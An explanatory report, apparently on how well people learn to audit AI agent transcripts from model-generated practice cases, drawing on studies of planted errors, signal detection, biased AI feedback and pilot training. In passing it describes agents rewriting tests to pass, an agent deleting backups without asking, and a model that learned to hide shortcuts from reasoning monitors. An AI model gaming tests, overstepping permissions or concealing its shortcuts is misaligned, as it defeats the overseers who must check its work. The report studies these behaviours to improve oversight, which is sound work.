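The study also shows that errors in an answer key can look like a blind spot. Mahmud at first labelled a design as faulty if it failed a simulated test. Bugs from one source then seemed especially hard, because most models missed 30 to 50 per cent of them. On inspection, six of the designs labelled faulty across the whole collection worked properly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of all recorded misses. After Mahmud removed them, nine of the twelve models missed no bugs from the source that had seemed especially hard.

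Asking a model whether planted faults look real is a weak safeguard, since models share many errors. *DebugBench* (2024), a collection of bugs that a model planted, concluded that its bugs did not differ significantly from real ones. It based this partly on GPT-4's and Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of which bugs were likely to occur in practice.

### Errors that leave nothing to see

A fault can also be an omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The first set of errors was so easy that the models found almost all of them. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important passages instead of inserting mistakes.

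The best system caught 71 of the final 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, the paper no longer said that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, an omission that a careful reviewer would have asked about.

AI agents can fail by omission too. An agent that skips the last safety test before releasing software leaves no suspicious line in the transcript, so the auditor has to notice that a step is missing. If an instructor makes practice cases by asking a model to insert bad actions into good transcripts, trainees will never practise spotting missing steps.

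Litvak did not measure false alarms. In one of its settings, GPT-5.5 caught 66 planted errors but made 704 comments on the ten papers. The papers had natural errors that nobody had catalogued, so some of the other comments may have been correct. Litvak drew its planted errors evenly from a list of 62 kinds, and nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers.

### How well experts catch planted AI errors

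In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts with teaching experience score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI model's scores and reasons, and said how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them about the changes.

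The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors and with 10 per cent of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of the two-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point ones, so an instructor can raise or lower a trainee's results by choosing bigger or smaller errors. They caught 51 per cent of undeserved praise and 40 per cent of undeserved criticism.

Even these figures may overstate how well the experts detect errors. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but dropped eight as unsuitable, because they wanted only errors that a person could verify from the video. Natural errors are not filtered this way. The AI had also made six sizeable errors of its own in the unaltered scores, but the analysis of error detection left these out.

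The experts rarely acted on what they noticed. They revised 21 per cent of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17 per cent after seeing a correct score. They also missed natural faults in the videos. When one narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, all 12 experts accepted the explanation, but the AI pointed out the mistake.

### Practice that included the right errors and still failed

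Language models trained on planted errors can fail to recognise natural ones, even when the planted errors are almost exact copies. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach small models to correct their own mistakes in multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. They first studied models' mistakes, then wrote software that inserted similar ones into correct solutions. Each inserted mistake was followed by an admission of error and the correct step. The trained models then had to continue solutions that broke off just after a mistake, either inserted by the software or made naturally by a version of the same model.

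| Model and task | Recognised inserted errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Poor coverage does not explain the multiplication results. For each of 100 natural errors, Wu and colleagues had the software produce 10,000 mistakes at the same point in the solution. At least one was an exact copy of the natural error in 95 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Qwen2.5 corrected 99 per cent of the inserted multiplication errors but only 40 per cent of the natural ones. It sometimes pointed out a mistake and then repeated it.

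Wu and colleagues think the difference lies in the context. Their software put errors in random places, whereas natural errors occur where a particular model tends to go wrong. The same could be true of AI agents. An agent is more likely to cheat after hours of failed attempts, and by then the transcript may be full of plausible reasons for what it does next. A model that inserts cheating at a random point leaves out those attempts and reasons.

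The comparison with people is limited. These models had to notice the kinds of mistakes they tended to make themselves, which is harder than checking someone else's work. They were also very small, and a person can often learn from one explained example what a model fails to learn from thousands. Still, the experiment shows that a practice set can contain nearly every natural error and not prepare a learner to recognise them.

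### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

A trainee who catches more faults after practice may not have become any better at telling faulty transcripts from clean ones. She may just be flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, developed to study how observers pick out faint signals, separates the two explanations. Sensitivity is how well she can tell faulty cases from clean ones. Her decision criterion is how much evidence she needs before she flags a case. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, they are

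sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A criterion of zero means she misses faults at the same rate as she flags clean cases. She leans towards passing cases when the criterion is positive and towards flagging them when it is negative.

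Take the trainee who caught 10 of 20 failures before practice and 15 afterwards, when she also flagged 8 of 80 clean transcripts. Suppose that before practice she had flagged only 2 of the 80:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 50% | 2.5% | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| After practice | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |

Her sensitivity has not changed. The course has only made her more suspicious, and an instructor could have done that by telling her to flag anything doubtful. By the same calculation, the experts in Dong and colleagues' study had a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so they were rather reluctant to object.

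In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 caught 98 per cent of the faulty designs and Claude Haiku 5.5, using extended reasoning, caught 97 per cent. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 59 per cent of the correct designs, compared with less than 2 per cent for Haiku, a difference that an exam with only planted faults would not have shown.

Reviewers who flag too much can also be right by accident. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 per cent of the faulty designs but identified the actual defect in only 41 per cent. Trainees should therefore have to say where the fault is, not just that there is one.

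An agent's explanation can also shift the criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how much detail each recommendation included about the checks behind it. The models caught at least 99 per cent of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the most suspicious model's rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58 to 96 per cent. The rates for two Claude models barely changed.

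Anthropic's monitor had the opposite reaction to an agent's excuses. Chen and colleagues always showed their models a customer review that disproved the bad recommendation. Whether reading an agent's account makes people more suspicious or more trusting probably depends on how easily they can check it.

### When faults become rare

Half the transcripts in a practice set might contain a fault, because clean ones seem a waste of a trainee's time. In real work the share may be one in a hundred or far lower. An auditor who keeps the same criterion will then raise mostly false alarms. The best criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs:

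c = ln[(clean cases ÷ faulty cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula assumes that the evidence in clean and faulty cases varies along bell curves of the same width. For an auditor with a sensitivity of 2 who reads 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them faulty, the results would be as follows:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best criterion | Faulty transcripts caught | Clean transcripts flagged |
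|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times as high | 0 | 84 | 1,571 |
| 13 times as high | 1 | 50 | 225 |
| The same | 2.3 | 10 | 5 |

A criterion of 0 is also best for a practice set in which half the cases are faulty and both mistakes are equally bad. If she keeps it for the audit, only about one flag in 20 is correct, and colleagues may stop taking her flags seriously. If she adjusts it fully for how rare faults are and still treats both mistakes as equally bad, she misses 90 of the 100 faulty cases. For failures as serious as breaking into outside systems, an organisation might well accept 1,571 false alarms, but it has to decide that in advance and tell its auditors.

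People adjust their criterion without being told to, and not always to a sensible level. In experiments published in 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Follow-up experiments in 2007 traced the increase to a change in criterion, not sensitivity. The group later tested newly trained airport screeners, who also missed more targets when targets were rare.

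An auditor fresh from a course full of faults may therefore flag too much at first, and then too little after months of clean transcripts. In the 2007 experiments, volunteers who had short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept a good criterion afterwards, when targets were rare and they got no feedback. This suggests that regular refreshers with many faults can help auditors. But the searches in those experiments took seconds, and nobody knows whether the same schedule would work for transcripts that take hours to read.

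Airports use software called threat image projection to add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags during normal screening. The software then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. Screeners see more weapons this way, and their employer can estimate how often they spot them, which it couldn't do from real weapons alone because they are too rare. An audit team could also mix planted transcripts into its normal workload to estimate how often auditors catch faults. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault the team planted, and it would be useless if auditors could recognise the planted transcripts by their style.

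Developers of automatic bug detectors have had the same trouble with rare faults. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) attributes the detectors' poor results to training on equal numbers of clean programs and planted bugs, when real bugs are rare and differ from planted ones. It proposes training first on a balanced set with planted bugs, then on a set with a few real bugs among much more clean code. The same order would make sense for people, who could learn what to look for before they have to search for it, but the method was designed for software.

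### What phishing exercises achieve

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate a criminal's attempt to steal passwords, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks on the link. This is practice on planted faults during normal work, and one of the few kinds that researchers have tested on a large scale. In a trial published in 2025, Ho and colleagues sent ten such emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Some employees received training when they clicked, and others did not. The trained employees' failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the untrained employees.

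The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31 per cent clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. An organisation that used only the password email would have concluded that its staff almost never fall for phishing.

Most employees spent very little time on the lessons, so the result applies more to brief, unwanted training than to a course that auditors choose to take. All the emails in the trial were simulated attacks, so it could not measure how the training affected responses to real ones.

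### When a practised cue stops working

Even a cue that works on natural failures can stop working when developers change how they train their models. Agents that take shortcuts, such as rewriting a test so that it passes, often describe them in their written reasoning. Trainees who practise on such transcripts will learn to look for these descriptions because that is quicker than checking the work.

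In October 2026 Google published evidence that this cue can fade. In a small training run, it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google did not use the run with the misapplied penalty in any model it released.

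If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. An auditor who had learned to rely on admissions would have missed 11 of the first 100 and 46 of the later 126. She would not have seen this problem in her practice transcripts, because the model produced them when admissions were still a reliable cue.

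## What trainees learn from a model's wrong answers and feedback

A trainee will keep relying on a worthless cue if her practice scenarios reward her for it. When a model runs the practice, it sets the answer key, compares the trainee's answer with the key and explains the result, and an error in any of these steps can reward such a cue.

### How a wrong answer key rewards a miss

Suppose an agent is told to cut a company's storage costs. Without asking, it deletes every backup that nobody has opened for a year, then reports the saving. The instructor had asked the generator for a well-behaved agent, so the answer key lists the transcript as "clean". One trainee objects that the agent should have asked before destroying backups. The model marks her wrong and explains that the company wanted unused files gone. Another trainee notices nothing odd and gets full marks for passing the transcript.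 This feedback gives the first trainee a reason to doubt her sound judgement, and nothing in it prompts the second to look harder next time.

Even with a correct answer key, the model can mark or explain a trainee's answer badly. If the first trainee writes that the agent "removed the safety net", the model may not recognise this as the fault listed in the key. Or it may mark her right but explain that some of the backups were too recent to delete, and she may then learn a rule about the age of files instead of one about asking permission.

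Wrong answer keys also distort the ranking of trainees. If 5 of 50 keys are wrong, a trainee who judges every case correctly scores 90 per cent, while one who makes exactly the same mistakes as the model scores 100. An organisation that hired the top scorers would select people who share the model's mistakes, even if the course had taught them nothing.

Errors in the answer key can mislead trainees more when they cluster on one kind of failure than when they are scattered. If one key in ten is wrong at random, a trainee who flags deleted backups is still marked correctly about nine times out of ten, so she can learn the right rule. If the same number of errors all fall on deleted backups, she may be marked wrong every time she flags one. A reviewer who samples answer keys should therefore check which kinds of failure the errors concern, not only how many there are.

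### People who copied a biased system after it was gone

The most direct evidence that people adopt a machine's errors comes from a made-up medical task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people images of 2,500 dark and light cells, supposedly tissue samples, and asked them to diagnose a fictitious disease. A majority of one colour meant the patient was ill, and a majority of the other meant the patient was healthy. For some participants, a label above each image showed what they believed was an AI's recommendation. In the first two experiments, the recommendation was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark and 60 per cent light.

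In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the labels misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase in which everyone worked without the AI. People who had used it earlier still made more errors on the same kind of sample. They also gave the AI's usual wrong answer on an average of 2.9 of five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used the AI.

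In the third experiment, practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's wrong labels. Participants who did so misjudged 7 per cent of the critical samples on their own and 37 per cent once the labels appeared. Those who used the AI first hardly improved after it was removed.

For *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), the same researchers ran three more experiments and tested whether a warning helped. The table gives the share of samples people misjudged, counting only the kind on which the AI was always wrong:

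| Experiment | With the AI's advice | Later, without it | People who had received no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third experiment, with a warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

The AI got all of these samples wrong, so any that a person also misjudges are missed by both. At the 2026 rates, that would happen with 240 of 1,000 such samples if the person had earlier worked with the AI without being warned, and with 60 if the person had never used it.

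Most participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, including 58 per cent of the AI users in the second 2023 experiment and 81 per cent of participants in the third. In the third 2026 experiment, unwarned participants who had noticed errors estimated the error rate at 19 per cent on average, close to the true figure of 17 per cent. So people can have a fair idea of how often a system is wrong and still follow its wrong answers.

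The warning said that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. In the second experiment of 2026, with 198 people, it clearly reduced errors. In the third, with 243, it made almost no difference while the labels were on the screen. Afterwards, warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones, but not significantly fewer. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had advice and the warned group did not. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups would be.

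The wording of the warning may matter too. In the first experiment of 2026, participants who read that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong misjudged 13 per cent of the critical samples while using the AI, compared with 29 per cent of those who read nothing about its accuracy. Participants who read that 80 per cent were correct misjudged 20 per cent. A warning is easy to give, so an instructor might as well tell trainees how often the answer keys are wrong. But trainees still won't know which keys are wrong, and the warning did not stop participants from leaning towards the AI's answer on the evenly split samples.

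These experiments differ from a course in several ways. The labels appeared beside the images before people answered, and nobody graded their answers. The online sessions in 2026 took about 13 or 14 minutes, and the phase without AI followed immediately, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. Participants could have checked every label by looking at the image. An auditor often has no such simple check, so she may find it harder to notice that the model is wrong.

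### Seeing the AI's answer afterwards

Other experiments come closer to feedback, because people answered before seeing the AI's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers gave that answer 65 per cent of the time.

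Fifty new people then judged 300 sets alongside this model. For each set, they gave an initial answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers were balanced before they began working with the model. Once they did, the share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last, even though they gave each one before seeing the model's answer to that set. Participants who saw another person's answers instead showed no such drift.

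Part of the difference came from what participants believed about their partner. The share of "more sad" answers rose only to 55 per cent when the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, and to about the same level when they presented a person's answers as an AI's. Participants also changed their minds in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. Trainees may therefore be influenced more by marks they know came from a model, though neither kind of partner in this experiment told participants whether they were right.

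A generator can amplify a small human error before passing it on. When Glickman and Sharot trained the same kind of model on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", its answers had the same bias. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time. When labels follow no other pattern, a model is most accurate if it always gives the more common answer. Something similar could happen to a grader trained on verdicts from experts who often disagree, and the cases they disagree on are where trainees most need guidance.

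A further experiment supports the distinction between clustered and scattered errors. The researchers asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and paired them in turn with three simple programs. One was always accurate, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of the same average size in both directions. Working with the biased program raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The program with scattered errors caused no significant bias. The accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

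The biased program had a small effect in that experiment, but participants spent only 30 trials with it. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with the biased program alone for five blocks, and the bias it induced averaged 5 points and grew over time. Participants also said that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equal in size. Trainees' own reports are therefore a poor way to tell whether a model has misled them.

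People can also pick up a bias from examples without answers or grades. Glickman and Sharot asked participants which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose white men more often after the image generator Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers were shown to them, 85 per cent of which showed white men. Pictures of abstract patterns had no such effect. A practice set could shape an auditor's idea of a typical offender in the same way, even if every answer key were correct.

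All of these experiments tested quick judgements about pictures, and none included explanations. An auditor has time to give reasons and compare a verdict with the company's rules, which may help her resist the model's influence. But a model that explains its verdicts also gives her reasons to accept them.

### Dependence on help and false beliefs

A person may do badly after losing an AI's help because she never learned to do the work herself, or because she learned something false. In the first case, she needs more practice without help, but if the answer keys are wrong, more practice can reinforce the error.

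Most studies of AI tutors are about whether students come to depend on them. In a trial published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey mathematics practice sessions. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam in which nobody had AI. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of full answers and drew on teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes. They did 127 per cent better in practice than the students without AI, and about the same in the exam.

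The usual explanation is that students let the ordinary chatbot solve the problems for them. But the chatbot also got many of the problems wrong, so some students may have learned wrong methods from it. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from total exam scores alone. They would have to check whether students' wrong answers matched the chatbot's. The safer version both withheld answers and added teachers' solutions, so the trial doesn't show which change protected the students.

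Another trial published in 2025 had a much better result. Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class. Students typically learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. Here too, instructors had given the tutor step-by-step solutions. The trial shows that a model can be very good at explaining answers that experts have written, but it did not test whether the model could work out the right answers itself. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they did not measure how much students remembered later.

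Vicente and Matute considered two explanations for their results: people may have been slow to take back control of the task, or they may have learned the AI's error. The pattern of mistakes points mainly to learning. In the third experiment in their 2023 paper, people who had used the AI later misjudged 33 per cent of the samples with 40 per cent dark cells, but only 1 per cent of those with 60 per cent dark cells. People who had not yet used the AI misjudged 7 per cent and 4 per cent, respectively. Both kinds of sample are equally close to an even split, so carelessness alone should have produced errors on both.

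In signal detection terms, the AI had mostly changed people's criterion. If the AI's favoured answer counts as a flag, a rough calculation from these averages gives a sensitivity of 2.8 for people who had used the AI and 3.2 for those who had not. The criterion differed much more, at −0.9 for people who had used the AI and −0.1 for those who had not. People who had used the AI could still tell the samples apart fairly well, but on close calls they were much more inclined to give the answer the AI would have given.

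### Practice with and without feedback

A model's feedback can mislead, but a trial with trainee counsellors suggests that leaving it out also has a drawback. For *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) recruited 94 novices in the United States and Britain, most of whom had studied psychology, social work or a related subject. Each spent 75 minutes online. After a short tutorial, they had a ten-minute text conversation with an AI patient, then practised for twenty minutes with a second and had ten minutes with a third.

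The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to receive AI feedback during the twenty minutes of practice. For each message a participant sent, the feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses, explained what the message should have achieved and could suggest a better one. GPT-4o played the patients, which experienced counsellors had created. The feedback came from Llama 2, an older, smaller model trained on feedback that experts had annotated.

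Software then compared each person's first and last conversations. The table shows the change in percentage points in the share of messages that used each skill:

| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Strong reflections (giving back what the client has said) | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
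| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Suggestions that needed improvement | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

The group with feedback improved significantly in reflections and questions, but not significantly more than the group without it. The difference between the groups was significant only for empathy, where it was large (d = 0.72). The trial therefore gives good evidence that feedback helped with empathy, but only weak evidence that it helped with the other skills.

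Louie and colleagues think the patients' reactions explain much of the pattern. The AI patients had instructions to resist advice, so participants in both groups gave bad advice less often. But the patients did not respond better to empathetic messages, and people who practised alone had no other sign that empathy mattered. A simulated agent scripted to deny everything could discourage good questions in the same way.

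Practice without feedback may not have caused the fall in empathy. Everyone met the three patients in the same order, and the last one was less open about her feelings, which may have led participants to ask for information instead of offering sympathy. The study also had no group that skipped the practice in between. Comparing the two groups avoids the problem of differences between patients, since both groups met the same ones, but it shows only that practice with feedback was better than practice without it.

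Participants could not tell how they were doing, so self-assessment would have missed the problem that the feedback corrected. Those who practised alone gained 0.36 points on an eight-point scale of confidence in their listening skills, while their use of empathy fell. After the last conversation, 48 per cent of them said they had used suggestions well, compared with 14 per cent of those who had received feedback.

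Many participants disputed the feedback. One pointed out that the patient had plainly stated the feelings she was accused of assuming. Another found advice against an open question followed by a recommendation to ask one. A participant with experience of addiction cases objected to repeated advice to show empathy with a father who used drugs, arguing that concern should have shifted to the family, and said "I'd be calling Child Protection Services". The feedback covered eight skills but not recognising danger to a child, and a trainee without experience of addiction cases would have had no reason to object to the advice.

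The result would be stronger if success had been measured independently of the feedback. The researchers used the same expert-labelled counselling conversations to train both the feedback model and the software that scored participants, so the trial partly measured whether people had moved closer to the standard the feedback taught. If the experts had overlooked a skill, it would be missing from both the feedback and the scores. The scoring software was also far from perfect, with F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a figure between 0 and 1, ranging from 0.56 to 0.77 for the four skills.

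Participants had their last conversation minutes after the practice, again with an AI patient. The researchers did not test whether the gains lasted or helped a real client. Participants might have learned skills that work with people, or only how to handle this kind of AI patient and get high scores from this kind of scorer.

### Five weeks in a psychotherapy course

A follow-up study moved the system from a single session into a graduate course. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026), 25 students held spoken conversations with AI patients over five weeks. After each of 171 sessions, the software randomly chose whether to give the student AI feedback, and whether to ask for reflection on particular replies or on the whole session. Each student therefore tried several kinds of review, usually over about seven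 sessions.

Students gave the highest ratings to reviews that combined AI feedback with reflection on particular replies. In these reviews, they compared their own wording with the AI's and then wrote a new version. They rated the reviews' value for learning at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for general reflection without AI. Yet their use of strong questions fell significantly in the session after this kind of review, which an instructor relying on the ratings would have missed. The fall may be due to chance, since the researchers tested several skills and kinds of review. They suggest that students may have been trying approaches that the scoring software did not measure.

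The AI's suggestions strongly influenced what students wrote. Students kept their original wording in 5 of 10 cases when they reflected on a reply without AI feedback, but in only 2 of 17 when they had feedback. In 10 of the other 15 they combined their wording with the AI's, and in 5 they copied the AI's version exactly. Combining the two shows that students were thinking about the suggestions, but not that their replies improved. These few answers also came from an optional exercise, which students completed after only 18 per cent of the sessions that offered it.

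By then the course had moved on from basic listening skills, but the feedback still focused on them. Fifteen of the 25 students wanted more variety in what it assessed. One called it "repetitive and narrowly focused" and said it offered no alternatives when she tried new techniques. Auditors face the same risk if the marking scheme stays fixed while the kinds of failure change. A trainee may correctly notice a new kind of problem and get no feedback on it, while the model praises her again for spotting a rewritten test.

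### When a model approves its own cases

Developers often have a model check its own practice cases. This can catch slips, such as a transcript that leaves out the intended fault. It is unlikely to catch errors of judgment, because a model that marked deleting backups as acceptable in the answer key will probably approve that answer when it checks the key. A related model may not help much, since related models share many errors.

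*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a model's check of its own work can differ from an outside check. The researchers used 11 models to write 16,500 descriptions of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. For a third of these, the model received a diagram, based on an established psychological theory, of how the patient's memories, beliefs and habits influenced one another and kept the disorder going. The same model then checked its text for each link in the diagram and added a sentence for any link it found missing. With ten of the eleven models, most descriptions passed this check on the first attempt.

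An outside model then looked for the links in a sample of descriptions without seeing the diagrams. It found 75 per cent of the links that should have been there, but also reported 35 per cent of those that should not. Some of these errors may have been the outside model's own, and the two checks worked differently. Even so, the outside model could not recover a quarter of the intended links from the text alone, although the first check had approved most of the texts. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that their checking loop has limits.

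Another third of the descriptions went through the same process without a diagram, and the outside model recovered the intended links from these no better than chance. So the checking loop could help a model follow a specification, but the specification had to come from outside the loop. Similarly, in an auditing course, a model can check that a transcript contains an agent that deletes backups, but people still have to decide whether that is a failure.

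The researchers also asked 100 licensed clinicians to judge some of the descriptions. The clinicians thought humans had written 85 per cent of those based on diagrams, compared with 22 per cent of those written from a few personal details. This is a good result for realism, but a realistic case can still have a wrong answer key. Trainees may even be less inclined to question a wrong key when the case seems human-written.

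Adding more graders until they agree doesn't solve the problem. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) warns of circular validation when language models both label educational data and judge the results, and notes that people can also agree closely while sharing the same mistake. If every rater counts pupils as engaged only when they raise their hands, the raters will agree but overlook the quiet pupils who are paying attention. The paper recommends checking labels against something outside the grading process, such as whether they predict the outcome that matters. For an auditor's answer key, that could be what investigators later established about a real incident.

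### Expert rules and human review

A training project for emergency call-takers in Nashville gives people much more control over the grading. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes the project's first six months, in which 190 people completed 1,120 practice sessions. A language model plays the caller, who may be panicking or speak little English, and the system grades the trainee as soon as the call ends.

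The emergency service's procedures, not the model, define a good call. The researchers worked with local experts to translate 1,651 requirements from those procedures into formal rules, such as one requiring the call-taker to ask for the address within the first three turns. The language model is used only to answer narrow questions, such as whether a given passage contains a request for the address. The system then applies ordinary logic to determine whether the trainee met the requirement. Staff can trace a wrong grade to a particular rule or a particular answer from the model.

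On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts' assessments 94 to 96 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for the best method that left the whole assessment to a language model. In early tests, one small model solved 78 per cent of grading problems when the transcript and rules were short, but only 42 per cent when they were longer. Current models handle long texts far better, so the gap may now be smaller, but rules that people can read and correct would still be useful.

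Auditing an AI agent is harder to reduce to rules. An instructor can write "the agent must ask before deleting backups", but cannot write a rule for every harmful thing an agent might do. Written rules also have the blind spots of whoever wrote them, as the counselling feedback did when it left out the danger to a child. A mixed scheme might use fixed rules for clearly forbidden conduct and leave doubtful cases to a human instructor. The Nashville figures also cover only the accuracy of the grades, so they do not show whether trainees who received those grades handled real emergencies better.

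Trainees in Nashville can report a grade they think is wrong, and staff then compare it with the recording. One trainee complained that the system had given no credit for verifying an address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address but never confirmed the spelling or the cross-streets. Chen and Ma say that a substantial share of such reports reflect stress rather than faults in the system. Staff therefore can't accept every complaint, but they will miss real errors if they dismiss complaints without checking.

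The person who reviews a disputed grade can also be swayed by the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people evaluated answers from GPT-4 and were told that it was usually but not always right. In one study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. A reviewer could therefore read arguments for each verdict or, as in breast-cancer screening, look at the evidence before seeing the model's verdict.

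Appeals have a more basic weakness, which is that trainees contest only the marks they dislike. In the example of the deleted backups, the trainee who objected may appeal, but the one who missed the fault and got full marks has no reason to. If 5 keys in a set of 50 are wrong in this way, a trainee who spots three of the faults can contest three grades, and one who misses all five, as the model did, will contest none. In Nashville, staff also check grades against the recordings before passing the results to the trainers, whether or not anyone has complained. If there are too many transcripts to check them all, reviewers can check a random sample, as long as it includes answers that received full marks.

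## What varied and unpredictable practice adds

Checking answer keys improves only the cases the generator has already written. The generator can also write many more cases at almost no cost. An instructor who knows that some kinds of failure are missing may hope that enough variety in the others will make up for the gap. Airline pilots are a good test of this, because they practise a short list of emergencies and may later face one that is not on it.

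### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In 2013 the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a study of 18 working pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots first faced three emergencies in the form they knew from training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies then came unexpectedly and in forms they had not practised, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Geven argued that ordinary drills never make pilots recognise an emergency in the different forms it can take.

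That test changed the form of the emergencies as well as their timing. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues kept the emergency the same and changed only what pilots expected. Twenty pilots practised recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the air meets them at too steep an angle. Each pilot then faced two more stalls, one after a warning and one while expecting an exercise on disorientation. They followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them, even though they had just practised it. Distraction may explain part of the difference, because the researchers had asked them to look away from the instruments just as the surprise stall began.

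Real crews have had the same trouble. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings, did not recognise that the plane had stalled, and crashed. Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, note that 13 other crews had met similar airspeed failures. At least nine of them misdiagnosed the problem or did not diagnose it, and none seems to have used the correct procedure.

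### Why variety should help

If every rewritten test in a practice set appears in payment software, a trainee can't tell whether the type of software matters. If the software changes from case to case and only the rewritten test stays the same, she is more likely to learn the principle.

Mixing different problems also gives learners practice at working out what kind of problem they have. A pupil who does twenty division problems in a row never has to decide whether to divide. Auditors always have to make that kind of decision, since nobody tells them which failure a transcript contains, or whether it contains one. A trainee who works through a block of cases labelled "rewritten tests" gets no practice at it.

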